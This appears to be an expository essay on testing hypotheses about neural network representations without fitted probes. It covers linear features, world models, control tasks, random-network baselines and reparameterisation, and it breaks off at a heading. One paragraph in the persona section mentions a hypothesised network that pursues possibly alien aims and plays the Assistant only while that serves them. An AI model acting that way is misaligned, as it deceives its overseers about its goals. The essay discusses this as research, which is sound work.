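# Testing hypotheses about neural network representations without fitting parameters

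## Three hypotheses and what they predict without fitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody decides in advance what the network's intermediate results will mean, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it represents. They mostly do this by fitting a second, much smaller model that uses the intermediate results to predict something of interest, such as where a city lies or whether a review is favourable. They then report how well it predicts.

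Some hypotheses about representation can be tested without fitting parameters. If they are true, two quantities that can be measured separately must be equal, or one quantity must stay constant when something else changes. The experimenter measures both sides and compares them without adjusting anything to make them match. "Fit-free test" describes such a check but is not an established term. Three hypotheses can be tested this way: that networks store features as directions, that a network keeps one description of a situation and uses it for every question, and that a language model writes by imitating a character.

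### Activations, probes and steering

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It computes in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The activation at a layer is the vector, typically several thousand numbers long, that the layer outputs for a given input. The model calculates the next-token probabilities from the final activation and a stored vector for each token. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) write λ(x) for the final activation that the text x produces and γ(y) for the stored vector of the token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

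Training has two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts it further, mostly on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so that the Assistant responds the way the developer wants.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses this distinction. Steering can test whether the network uses the information. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the network runs and observes the effect on the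 output. A simple vector to use is a concept vector, which is the mean activation on texts about a concept minus the mean activation on other texts.

The direction that detects a concept (its reading vector) can differ from the direction that makes the network express it (its writing vector). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). These writing vectors are not at right angles, but the reading vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still recover both features without error, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector.

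### Linear features

The linear representation hypothesis, in the wording that made it popular in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They also distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

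It is less clear what a direction is supposed to do. Park and colleagues find three ideas in the literature. One is that the differences between paired words ("man" and "woman", "king" and "queen") all lie along a common line. Another is that a linear probe can measure a concept, and the third is that adding a suitable vector changes a concept without changing others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also distinguishes features that merely lie along a direction from features that obey the arithmetic of linearity, where two features together are represented by the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature by a longer vector. A direction that encodes the cosine of an angle meets only the weaker condition, because doubling it gives a different cosine, possibly an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same feature.

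If the hypothesis is false for some feature, a flexible enough probe may still extract the feature from the activations, but the feature would have no common direction. The step from "king" to "queen" would point in a different direction from the step from "man" to "woman", and a vector that changed a character's sex in one sentence might do something unrelated in the next. If the arithmetic reading is true and the two pairs differ only in sex, the two steps are the same vector, and this equality can be tested without a probe.

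### A unified world model

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes two competing hypotheses about what a language model learns. The model may learn a massive collection of correlations with no coherent model behind them. Alternatively, while compressing its training data, it may learn a world model, which is a compact model of the process that produced the data.

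*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes the second picture exact, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. There are two routes from a living room to a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. In the first, someone draws the plan directly from the room. In the second, a camera photographs the room, the network turns the photograph into activations, and a simple function maps the activations to a plan. The network contains a world model if both routes produce the same plan. In symbols, φ = g∘f∘α, where φ is the direct route, α the camera, f the network up to the chosen layer and g the simple function.

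The unified world model hypothesis adds that the network keeps one such description of the situation and uses it to answer every question about that situation. Li and colleagues do not assume this, and they suspect that the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a "local" world model, which operates only on some inputs.

A network could answer everything correctly even if the unified view were false for it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network as having several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, each used in a different context, like a program with the same routine pasted into a dozen files with small variations. The paper compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from ordinary training, and finds that their internal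 organisation is very different. Gurnee and Tegmark worried about a simpler case, in which a language model has one latitude direction for cities and another for natural landmarks. A single probe could add the two together and hide the split, so they trained probes with one type of place left out and tested them on that type. For the largest Llama-2 model, on places around the world, the average error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. That favours a shared direction, though the evidence still depends on a trained probe.

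The clearest example of a description that is only partly shared between tasks comes from an experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Core Francisco Park (2026) trained a network on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. One task was to give the distance between two cities, and another concerned angles. A map of the world appeared in the network's activations. Park then added 100 invented cities, called "Atlantis", and trained the network further on one task at a time. After learning about Atlantis through angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a considerable degree, but after learning about them through distances, it could use them only for distances.

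On the unified view, a model should give the same answers about two texts that describe the same situation in different ways, because its answers depend only on the situation. Testing this prediction requires no probe.

### Persona simulation

The last hypothesis applies only to language models. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent who probably produced the text so far, and that these inferred properties shape the continuation much as a writer's intentions would. The fullest recent version is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. It compares a pre-trained network to an author who has to keep track of the psychology of many characters, or personas, including the Assistant.

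According to the persona selection model, the network learns a probability distribution over personas during pre-training. Post-training then acts like evidence about the Assistant. When the developer trains the network to give a certain reply, hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the reply become more probable, and the others become less probable. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant can vary with context. The hypothesis does not require the Assistant to be one consistent character or the network to always stay in character, and it leaves open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. A test that makes assumptions about any of these points is testing more than the hypothesis.

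Alternatively, post-training might have built the Assistant from scratch, with internal representations unrelated to those for people and fictional characters. Marks and colleagues point out that networks can learn to pursue goals without characters to draw on, as game-playing programs did when they mastered chess and Go without human games. They describe a range of views, from the network as a neutral simulator with no aims of its own to a network that has aims, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Evidence that the network represents characters would not by itself rule out the second view, because a network would also need to represent the Assistant in order to play it for its own ends.

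Two equations can be derived here, though each requires additional assumptions. If a model's text comes from a mixture of possible authors, its successive predictions must be consistent with a single mixture that is updated as evidence comes in. If the Assistant is a character like any other, relations that hold among the network's other characters should still hold when the Assistant replaces one of them.

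### The form of a fit-free test

All these predictions have one shape:

> hypothesis + auxiliary assumptions ⟹ A = B

The experimenter sets a tolerance, then measures A and B separately and checks whether the size of their difference, A − B (the residual), falls within it. Li and colleagues remark that trained networks rarely compute anything perfectly, so a test shouldn't require strict equality, and that what counts as a good approximation depends on the context. The experimenter has to set the tolerance before seeing the residual, because almost any residual can be called small afterwards.

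Auxiliary assumptions are whatever else the derivation needs. In the Atlantis experiment, the shared-map hypothesis predicts that a city learned through distances will be usable for angles, but only if additional training places the new city on that map. Core Francisco Park therefore suggests that a failed prediction could mean either that the representation was fragmented or that the training method could not produce the right update.

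Whether a test is free of fitting depends on where the two sides of its equation come from. In the cleanest tests, the experimenter reads two probabilities off the model's output and compares them, without estimating anything. In a middle grade of test, one or both sides are plain averages, as concept vectors are. For example, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) uses the mean activation at layer 5 under the instruction "You are p", for each persona p, and the distance of that mean from the Assistant's. Averages have sampling error, but nobody has tuned them to the outcome.

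A test is a fit if someone optimises a quantity to make the relation hold. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark chose their probes' weights W to minimise ‖Y − HW‖², with a penalty on large weights, where H holds the activations and Y the true coordinates. That squared length is the residual under test. The definition of a linear feature that Lee and colleagues propose also counts as fitted, although it states a tolerance, because it requires only that some weights bring the error below that tolerance. Taking an average does not count as fitting, because the mean minimises the total squared distance to its samples, which is not the residual under test. By the same standard, an experimenter who tries every layer and reports the one with the smallest residual has fitted the layer.

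### An example with four words

In a simple example, four words are points in a plane, with "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (2, 0), "king" at (0, 3), and "queen" at one of three positions. A probe that labels a word "female" whenever its first coordinate exceeds 0.5 classifies all four words correctly for all three positions of "queen".

| Position of "queen" | Step from "man" to "woman" | Step from "king" to "queen" | Same direction? | Residual |
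|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | yes | 0 |
| (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | yes | 1 |
| (1, 5) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | no, 63° apart | 2.24 |

Checking whether the steps are equal distinguishes the cases, which the probe's score cannot do because it is perfect in all of them. With "queen" at (1, 5), the residual is longer than the step from "man" to "woman", so the prediction fails by any reasonable tolerance. The middle case, with "queen" at (3, 3), is not a counterexample under Park and colleagues' definition of a linear representation, which depends on the direction of the steps and lets their lengths vary. Predicting that the full vectors are equal requires the auxiliary assumption that the difference in sex is equally strong in both pairs.

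Fitting would make the equation hold in the last case. If we replace each vector (a, b) with the single number 2a + b, "man" becomes 0, "king" 3, "woman" 4 and "queen" 7, so the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" both equal 4. But the equation holds only because we chose the weights 2 and 1 to cancel the residual.

The relations that come up in actual tests are of four kinds:

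- **Closure:** steps that lead round a loop add up to zero, as "man" to "woman" to "queen" to "king" and back to "man" does when the four words form a parallelogram.
- **Symmetry:** exchanging two items, or shifting every item along by one (each month to the next, say), leaves a measured quantity unchanged.
- **Invariance:** inputs that differ only in ways the hypothesis counts as irrelevant, such as two sequences of moves that reach the same board position, produce the same output.
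- **Probability identity:** a model's probabilities obey a law that holds for any single distribution, for instance that P(x) times P(y given x) equals P(y) times P(x given y).

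## Why a good fit may not test a hypothesis

A probe's accuracy in predicting a property is evidence that the network represents that property only if the probe would have been unlikely to succeed without such a representation.

Suppose a researcher has n texts, each with a label and an activation of d numbers. To fit a linear probe, the researcher looks for weights w that solve Hw = y, where each row of H is an activation and y lists the labels. If n is no larger than d, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every y, including labels chosen by tossing a coin. Under that condition, a probe on 1,000 texts with activations of 4,000 numbers can always fit the labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the hypothesis.

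Researchers guard against this by scoring the probe on texts that it did not see in training. A probe trained on coin-toss labels then does no better than chance, because the labels of new texts are unpredictable. But a probe can also succeed on new texts when the network has only passed along the words and the probe itself computes the property from them. An activation usually preserves most of the information in the text that produced it, and the property is a function of that text, so a flexible probe with enough examples can learn to approximate the property from the activation.

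### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can predict labels that the network has not learned. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard task in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. This also works on new sentences if the probe saw their words in training.

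A probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.3% of words correctly in the real task and 92.8% in the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the gap between real and random accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear one. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, and the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

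Selectivity also changed the comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the activations of a network whose context-reading layers had never been trained, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy barely distinguished the two networks, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on the identity of each word.

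A high score on a control task shows that high accuracy was easy to get, but not how much the probe and the network each contributed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it unselective, although other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. A network can also help by making words easy to tell apart. If only the probe mattered, it should learn the random tags equally well from any representation.

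### Explanations of random networks

A more direct check is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions with the standard analysis of the time. These regions appeared because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

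Méloux and colleagues took BERT, a widely used language model, and set all its weights at random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted whether it was favourable better than chance on held-out sentences. A likely reason is that a random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a word like "awful" changes the average in a way that a probe can detect.

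They then turned the comparison into a significance test. They trained the same probe on the real network and on B copies with fresh random weights, counted the number k of copies on which the probe did at least as well, and computed p = (1 + k)/(B + 1). With their 20 copies, p can fall below 0.05 only if the probe does better on the real network than on every copy, since 1/21 is about 0.048 and 2/21 is about 0.095.

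On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance, but none scored significantly higher than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. A third experiment used a small model to repeat Gurnee and Tegmark's search for a map of the world. This time, the randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone carried some geographical information, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of its randomised copies. The evidence for a map therefore held up, though part of the map came from the word vectors rather than the layers above them.

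Méloux and colleagues list similar results for several methods besides probes, including dictionaries of features and diagrams of a network's internal circuits. They consider beating a random network a very weak test, because many incompatible explanations of a trained network can all pass it.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Interventions may not avoid this problem, because researchers usually use fitting to find the part of an activation to change. They then change that part and check whether the output changes exactly as their hypothesis about the network's algorithm predicts. If it does, they conclude that the network uses that part.

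*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the fitting is unrestricted. One of its tasks uses sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". A candidate algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, stores the answer as one bit, and then picks the other name. To test whether a network works like this, the experimenter runs it on two sentences, takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the bit in one, and puts it into the other. The score is the proportion of these swaps in which the network produces the name the algorithm predicts.

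An alignment map determines which part of the activation to swap. It is an invertible function φ that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which represent the bit. The experimenter trains φ so that the swaps have the predicted effects. Most studies restrict φ to linear functions, which amounts to assuming that features are linear, though the definition of a match between network and algorithm doesn't require this.

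Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction a perfect φ exists for any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

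Roughly, the second assumption means that an activation identifies its input, so φ can do the algorithm's work itself by containing, in effect, a lookup table of the outputs the algorithm would give after every swap. The third means that for each entry in the table, some activation produces the required output, and the inverse of φ can map to that activation.

In experiments, φ was a neural network of limited size trained on examples, so success was not guaranteed. On a logic task with two possible answers, flexible maps still scored over 80% on a small network with random weights. On the name task, they reached 100% on randomly initialised language models of every size tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The test therefore found an algorithm for choosing the right name in models that could not do the task, and the two smallest cannot do it even after full training.

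When the test sentences contained none of the names used to train φ, the flexible map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model but still matched the trained model perfectly. A linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. So a demanding enough held-out set can protect against overfitting, but an intervention does not if it was itself chosen by fitting. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that φ exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs.

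### When a fit counts as evidence

Philosophers and psychologists made the general point before anyone trained a probe. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, described how followers of Marx, Freud and Adler saw confirmations of their theories everywhere. He came to think this was a weakness, because whatever happened would have confirmed the theories. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, and the eclipse measurements of 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail had we not known the theory.

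Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noticed that better experiments made tests harder for a theory to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physical theory typically predicts a number, so a more precise measurement is more likely to expose a wrong theory. A psychological theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups almost always differ a little, and a large enough experiment will detect the difference. A theory with no merit then has about an even chance of predicting the direction correctly.

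Bayes' rule shows how little such a success is worth. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by

> P(success if the hypothesis is true) / P(success if it is false).

Passing a test multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of passing if it is true divided by the probability of passing if it is false. For Meehl's directional prediction, this ratio is about 1/0.5, so a flawless experiment at most doubles the odds. For a probe that would score well on almost any network, the ratio is close to 1. But if a hypothesis predicts an equality, and the two sides would agree as closely as they do only one time in fifty if it were false, a pass could multiply the odds by up to fifty. Making a probe more flexible, like enlarging Meehl's psychology experiment, makes success more likely even for a false hypothesis. More data in a fit-free test makes a false hypothesis less likely to pass, because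 reducing the sampling error makes it easier to detect an equality that is wrong by more than the tolerance.

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, applied the argument to theories with adjustable parameters. To judge a good fit, a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any of them was likely in the first place. Even if a theory is incompatible with many outcomes, a good fit does not test it when nobody expected those outcomes. Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

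Rodgers and Rowe answered with six examples, including Kepler's account of planetary orbits. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted the three examples from outside psychology as good practice but denied that they were counterexamples, because it was easy to see how the data might have contradicted each theory. For example, an ellipse has adjustable parameters, but most conceivable paths across the sky are not ellipses.

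Fitting is still useful, because an experimenter needs some idea of which directions to look at before testing whether two of them are equal, and probes and alignment maps are good at finding candidates. A fit can also become a real test if the researcher uses it to predict something it was not fitted to. Gurnee and Tegmark tested probes on a type of place left out of training, and Sutter and colleagues tested their fits on unfamiliar names. Interventions restrict a fit further when the experimenter fixes the vector first and then predicts its effect in a new setting. In each case, the new setting has to be different enough from the one used for fitting, and in the control tasks, new sentences made of old words were not.

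### A falsifiable test that depends on a fitted dictionary

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, asked interpretability researchers to state hypotheses that could fail. One of their case studies was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Earlier work had found that several popular methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's parameters were re-initialised, and that the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People found the maps convincing because people also look at edges. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition and pictures as a source of hypotheses, but to test those hypotheses by other means.

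The random-network test and the alignment-map theorem have since provided that sort of scrutiny. But *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 presentation, still described results in the field as "often unfalsifiable" and proposed using linguistic theory to limit which alignment maps are allowed.

Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, examined this problem for linear features by testing whether steering vectors encode their concepts. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a fitted dictionary of directions, often many thousands, that approximates any activation as a sum of a few entries. Researchers label the entries by looking at the texts that activate them. Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking the vector down into dictionary entries should turn up the entry for that concept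 more often than chance. The experiment used 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors, and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google. The right entry appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer beat chance after correction for multiple comparisons. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which were trained by gradient descent, were almost at right angles to the entries for their concepts.

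This is a prediction that could fail, and it did. But the derivation runs through the dictionary:

> linear features + a dictionary that has the concept, labels it correctly and can decompose steering vectors ⟹ recovery above chance

The last requirement is doubtful. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that steering vectors lie outside the range of activations these dictionaries are trained on, and contain negative amounts of some features, which the dictionaries cannot express. A concept vector is a difference between two means, so we should expect negative amounts. The dictionary may also lack the concept.

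Labels also cause difficulty because they usually describe what activates a dictionary entry, not what the entry does to the output. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that entries chosen for their effect on the output are better for steering than entries chosen for what activates them. Gradient descent optimises vectors for their effect on the output, so the vectors it finds may be effective at changing the output even if labels based on activation don't identify what they do.

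Two other results suggest that the choice of instrument matters. In a case described in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards the concept "service" raised the share of service-related dictionary features from 4.41% to 15.91%, although the text hardly changed. This is one illustrative case, and it measures the features active during steering rather than decomposing the vector itself, but it shows that a dictionary can detect a steering vector's concept. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines vectors that make a model perform a task even though standard decoding methods find no trace of the answer in them. A more flexible probe, checked with a control task, decoded five of ten such cases, so the earlier failures in those five were due to the decoder. Every decoder tried failed on the other five.

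Shukla's result is therefore evidence against the combined claim that features are linear and that the dictionary is adequate to find them. It counts more directly against the common practice of treating a steering vector's effect on behaviour as proof that the vector represents the concept. Evidence against linear features alone would require a prediction that does not depend on a fitted instrument.

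### A precedent from psychology: the QQ equality

Psychologists studying opinion polls have tested a prediction of this kind. The answer to a question can depend on which question came before it. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, but 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

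One group of psychologists models such effects with the mathematics of quantum theory, without supposing that the brain is a quantum device. Their models fitted the data well, but they had adjustable parameters, as did the rival models, so a sceptic could put the success down to flexibility. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, therefore tested a consequence that holds for every setting of the parameters. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, with each pair of answers written in the order in which people gave them,

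> p(A yes, B yes) + p(A no, B no) = p(B yes, A yes) + p(B no, A no).

Under the QQ ("quantum question") equality, the proportion of people who give the same answer to both questions does not depend on the order of the questions, even if the answers to each question do.

The derivation takes only a few lines. The model represents a person's state of mind as a vector ψ of length 1. Answering "yes" to A projects ψ onto a certain subspace, an operation written as a matrix P, and answering "no" applies I − P, where I is the identity matrix. Question B has a matrix Q in the same way. The probability of a sequence of answers is the squared length of what remains of ψ after the projections. Since a projection applied twice is the same as a projection applied once, the probability of two yeses with A first is ψᵀPQPψ, and the probability of two noes is ψᵀ(I − P)(I − Q)(I − P)ψ. Adding the matrices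 gives

> PQP + (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P) = I − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Exchanging P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the total is the same when B comes first. This holds for any number of dimensions, any angle between the subspaces, and any ψ, so there are no parameters to fit. The auxiliary assumption is that only the first question comes between the initial state and the second answer.

Wang and colleagues checked the equality in 70 national surveys, most of them with more than 1,000 respondents, and in two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it. In the Clinton and Gore poll, about 78% of those who answered both questions gave the same answer to both, whichever came first. The proportions for the two orders differed by about 0.3 percentage points, although the answers to each question shifted by seven or eight points. The equality failed for a pair of questions about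 the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson. The interviewers supplied background information along with those questions, which breaks the auxiliary assumption.

This is an excellent test by the standards of Meehl and of Roberts and Pashler, because the prediction was exact, it came from the theory without adjustment, and plausible data could have violated it. For example, suppose that half of the respondents privately favour A and 70% favour B, including everyone who favours A. If the first question's only effect were to make people more agreeable, so that a fifth of those who would have said "no" to the second question said "yes", then 74% would give the same answer to both questions with A first and 78% with B first.

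Wang and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported a quantum account of judgment, partly because no known cognitive principle implied the equality. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, replied that models built on ordinary probability can satisfy it too. For example, if a random fifth of the same respondents repeat their first answer whatever the second question is, support for B falls from 70% to 66% when B comes second, and support for A rises from 50% to 54%, an order effect like the one for Clinton and Gore. The repeaters' answers always match and the others' match 80% of the time, so the share of matching answers is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84% in both orders. The equality would also hold if some people always contradicted their first answer. The surveys had ruled out the agreeable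 mood, but they could not distinguish projections in an abstract space from people repeating themselves.

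## Choosing a quantity, a baseline and a tolerance

The two sides of the QQ equality are proportions of people, and anyone who counts the answers gets the same proportions. The values of activations, by contrast, depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and some equalities between them would hold in any network of the same design, or even between random vectors. An equality is a fair test only if none of these things explains it. The experimenter also has to decide how large a gap between the two sides to tolerate.

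### Changes of coordinates

Suppose one part of a network outputs a vector h and the next part multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If we change the first part to output Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹, the product is still WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The network computes the same function with different parameters and activations. A quantity that changes under this reparameterisation is a property of one set of parameters, not of the function.

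Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about linear features is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description. They compare three groups of transformations, each contained in the one before:

| Group | Permitted changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | h becomes Ah + t, for any invertible A and any t | equality of steps, parallel lines, the dimension of a subspace |
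| Similarity | the same, but A only rotates, reflects and rescales everything by one factor | also angles and cosines |
| Isometry | the same, without rescaling | also lengths and distances |

In the earlier example with four words, the step from "man" to "woman" equalled the step from "king" to "queen" when "queen" was at (2, 3). Any affine change preserves this equality, because t cancels out of each step and A transforms both steps in the same way. However, an affine change can alter the right angle at "man". If (a, b) becomes (a + b, b), "king" moves from (0, 3) to (3, 3) while "man" and "woman" stay where they are, and the angle shrinks to 45°.

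The size of a residual also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. With "queen" at (1, 5), the residual was slightly longer than the step from "man" to "woman". Stretching the second coordinate tenfold makes it ten times as long as that step, and stretching the first instead makes it about half as long as the step. So even if a hypothesis predicts only that steps are equal, a tolerance expressed as a length is meaningful only if lengths are. Yao and colleagues observe that, throughout the field, most of the evidence for the usual versions of the linear representation hypothesis relies on angles or lengths, although the hypotheses themselves do not need them.

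Probes and displacements respond differently to a change of coordinates. When h becomes Ah, a displacement v (such as a concept vector) becomes Av. A probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose, to give the same reading, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h. For example, if v = w = (1, 1) and A stretches the first coordinate tenfold, the displacement becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1). The angle between them grows from 0° to 79°, but w·v is still 2. An experimenter can therefore predict how much adding v will change the probe's reading in any coordinates, but needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates when predicting the cosine between v and w.

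Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that turns probes into displacements consistently under every invertible A is the one that turns them all into zero. Researchers nevertheless often compare probe weights with steering vectors by their cosine. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the reading and writing vectors of one feature can be almost perpendicular even in fixed coordinates. If both have lengths near 1, they must align closely, and different features must be nearly perpendicular to each other. A test that expects either result relies on the assumption that these lengths are near 1.

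### Where angles are safe

The reparameterisations that a real network allows depend on where the experimenter measures. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, computes a query vector q at one position and a key vector k at another, and uses only their dot product q·k. If we multiply the second coordinate of every key by three and divide the second coordinate of every query by three, all the products stay the same, but the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are 143° apart. The angle between two keys can therefore change without changing what the model computes. Many models also rotate pairs of coordinates in queries and keys to mark positions. This allows fewer reparameterisations, but each pair can still be rescaled separately, so the angles remain arbitrary.

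This matters in practice for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two versions of the same model that give identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest replacing the cosine with the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries that actually occur. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and reparameterising the head does not change it.

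The main activations that pass from layer to layer are safer because changes of coordinates inside an attention head don't affect them. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) changed the coordinates of these activations in five small language models, but only by rotations and reflections, which preserve angles. After each change, Karasan adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate and confirmed that the models' outputs stayed the same.

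Karasan showed that a popular way of counting the real directions of variation in a set of activations can give a different count when the activations are rotated. The method shuffles each coordinate independently across tokens, which destroys the relations between coordinates, and keeps the leading directions whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. The count depends on the choice of coordinates because shuffling preserves the spread of each coordinate, which a rotation changes. In the median comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of texts. It also changed the decision for 26% of texts when using a score based on the count, which was intended to detect whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question.

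In a control on four of the models, new shuffles without a rotation changed a median of 6% of the counts and none of 1,200 decisions, so randomness in the shuffling was not responsible. In another control, the variances of the real data stayed the same under rotation, up to rounding error, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed, so the problem was the baseline. Karasan also proved that when every rotation is allowed, no baseline made from the data alone can at once keep each coordinate's distribution, rotate along with the data and remove the correlations between coordinates. Random vectors with the same total variance, spread equally in all directions, meet the last two conditions, which are the ones that matter for most fit-free tests.

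Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a single trained network is a fact about that network, but they point out that anyone who generalises from it has to show that the geometry recurs when the network is trained again.

A similarity value measured in one network may not recur in others, even if every network does the task equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The arrangement can be rotated by any angle φ, and the input can still be recovered perfectly. For inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the activations of neighbouring inputs have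 a cosine similarity of sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°. A prediction that neighbouring inputs have perpendicular activations would therefore pass or fail depending on which φ training happened to produce, while a prediction that all four neighbouring pairs are equally similar would pass for every φ.

They then trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. A standard measure of similarity between networks fell sharply as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91), while the offset had no visible relation to the error. The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the circle, and it disappears if shifting the inputs merely rotates the activations. The result also depends on all directions mattering equally in the task. If upright characters mattered more than tilted ones, the offset could affect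 performance.

### What the network's design guarantees

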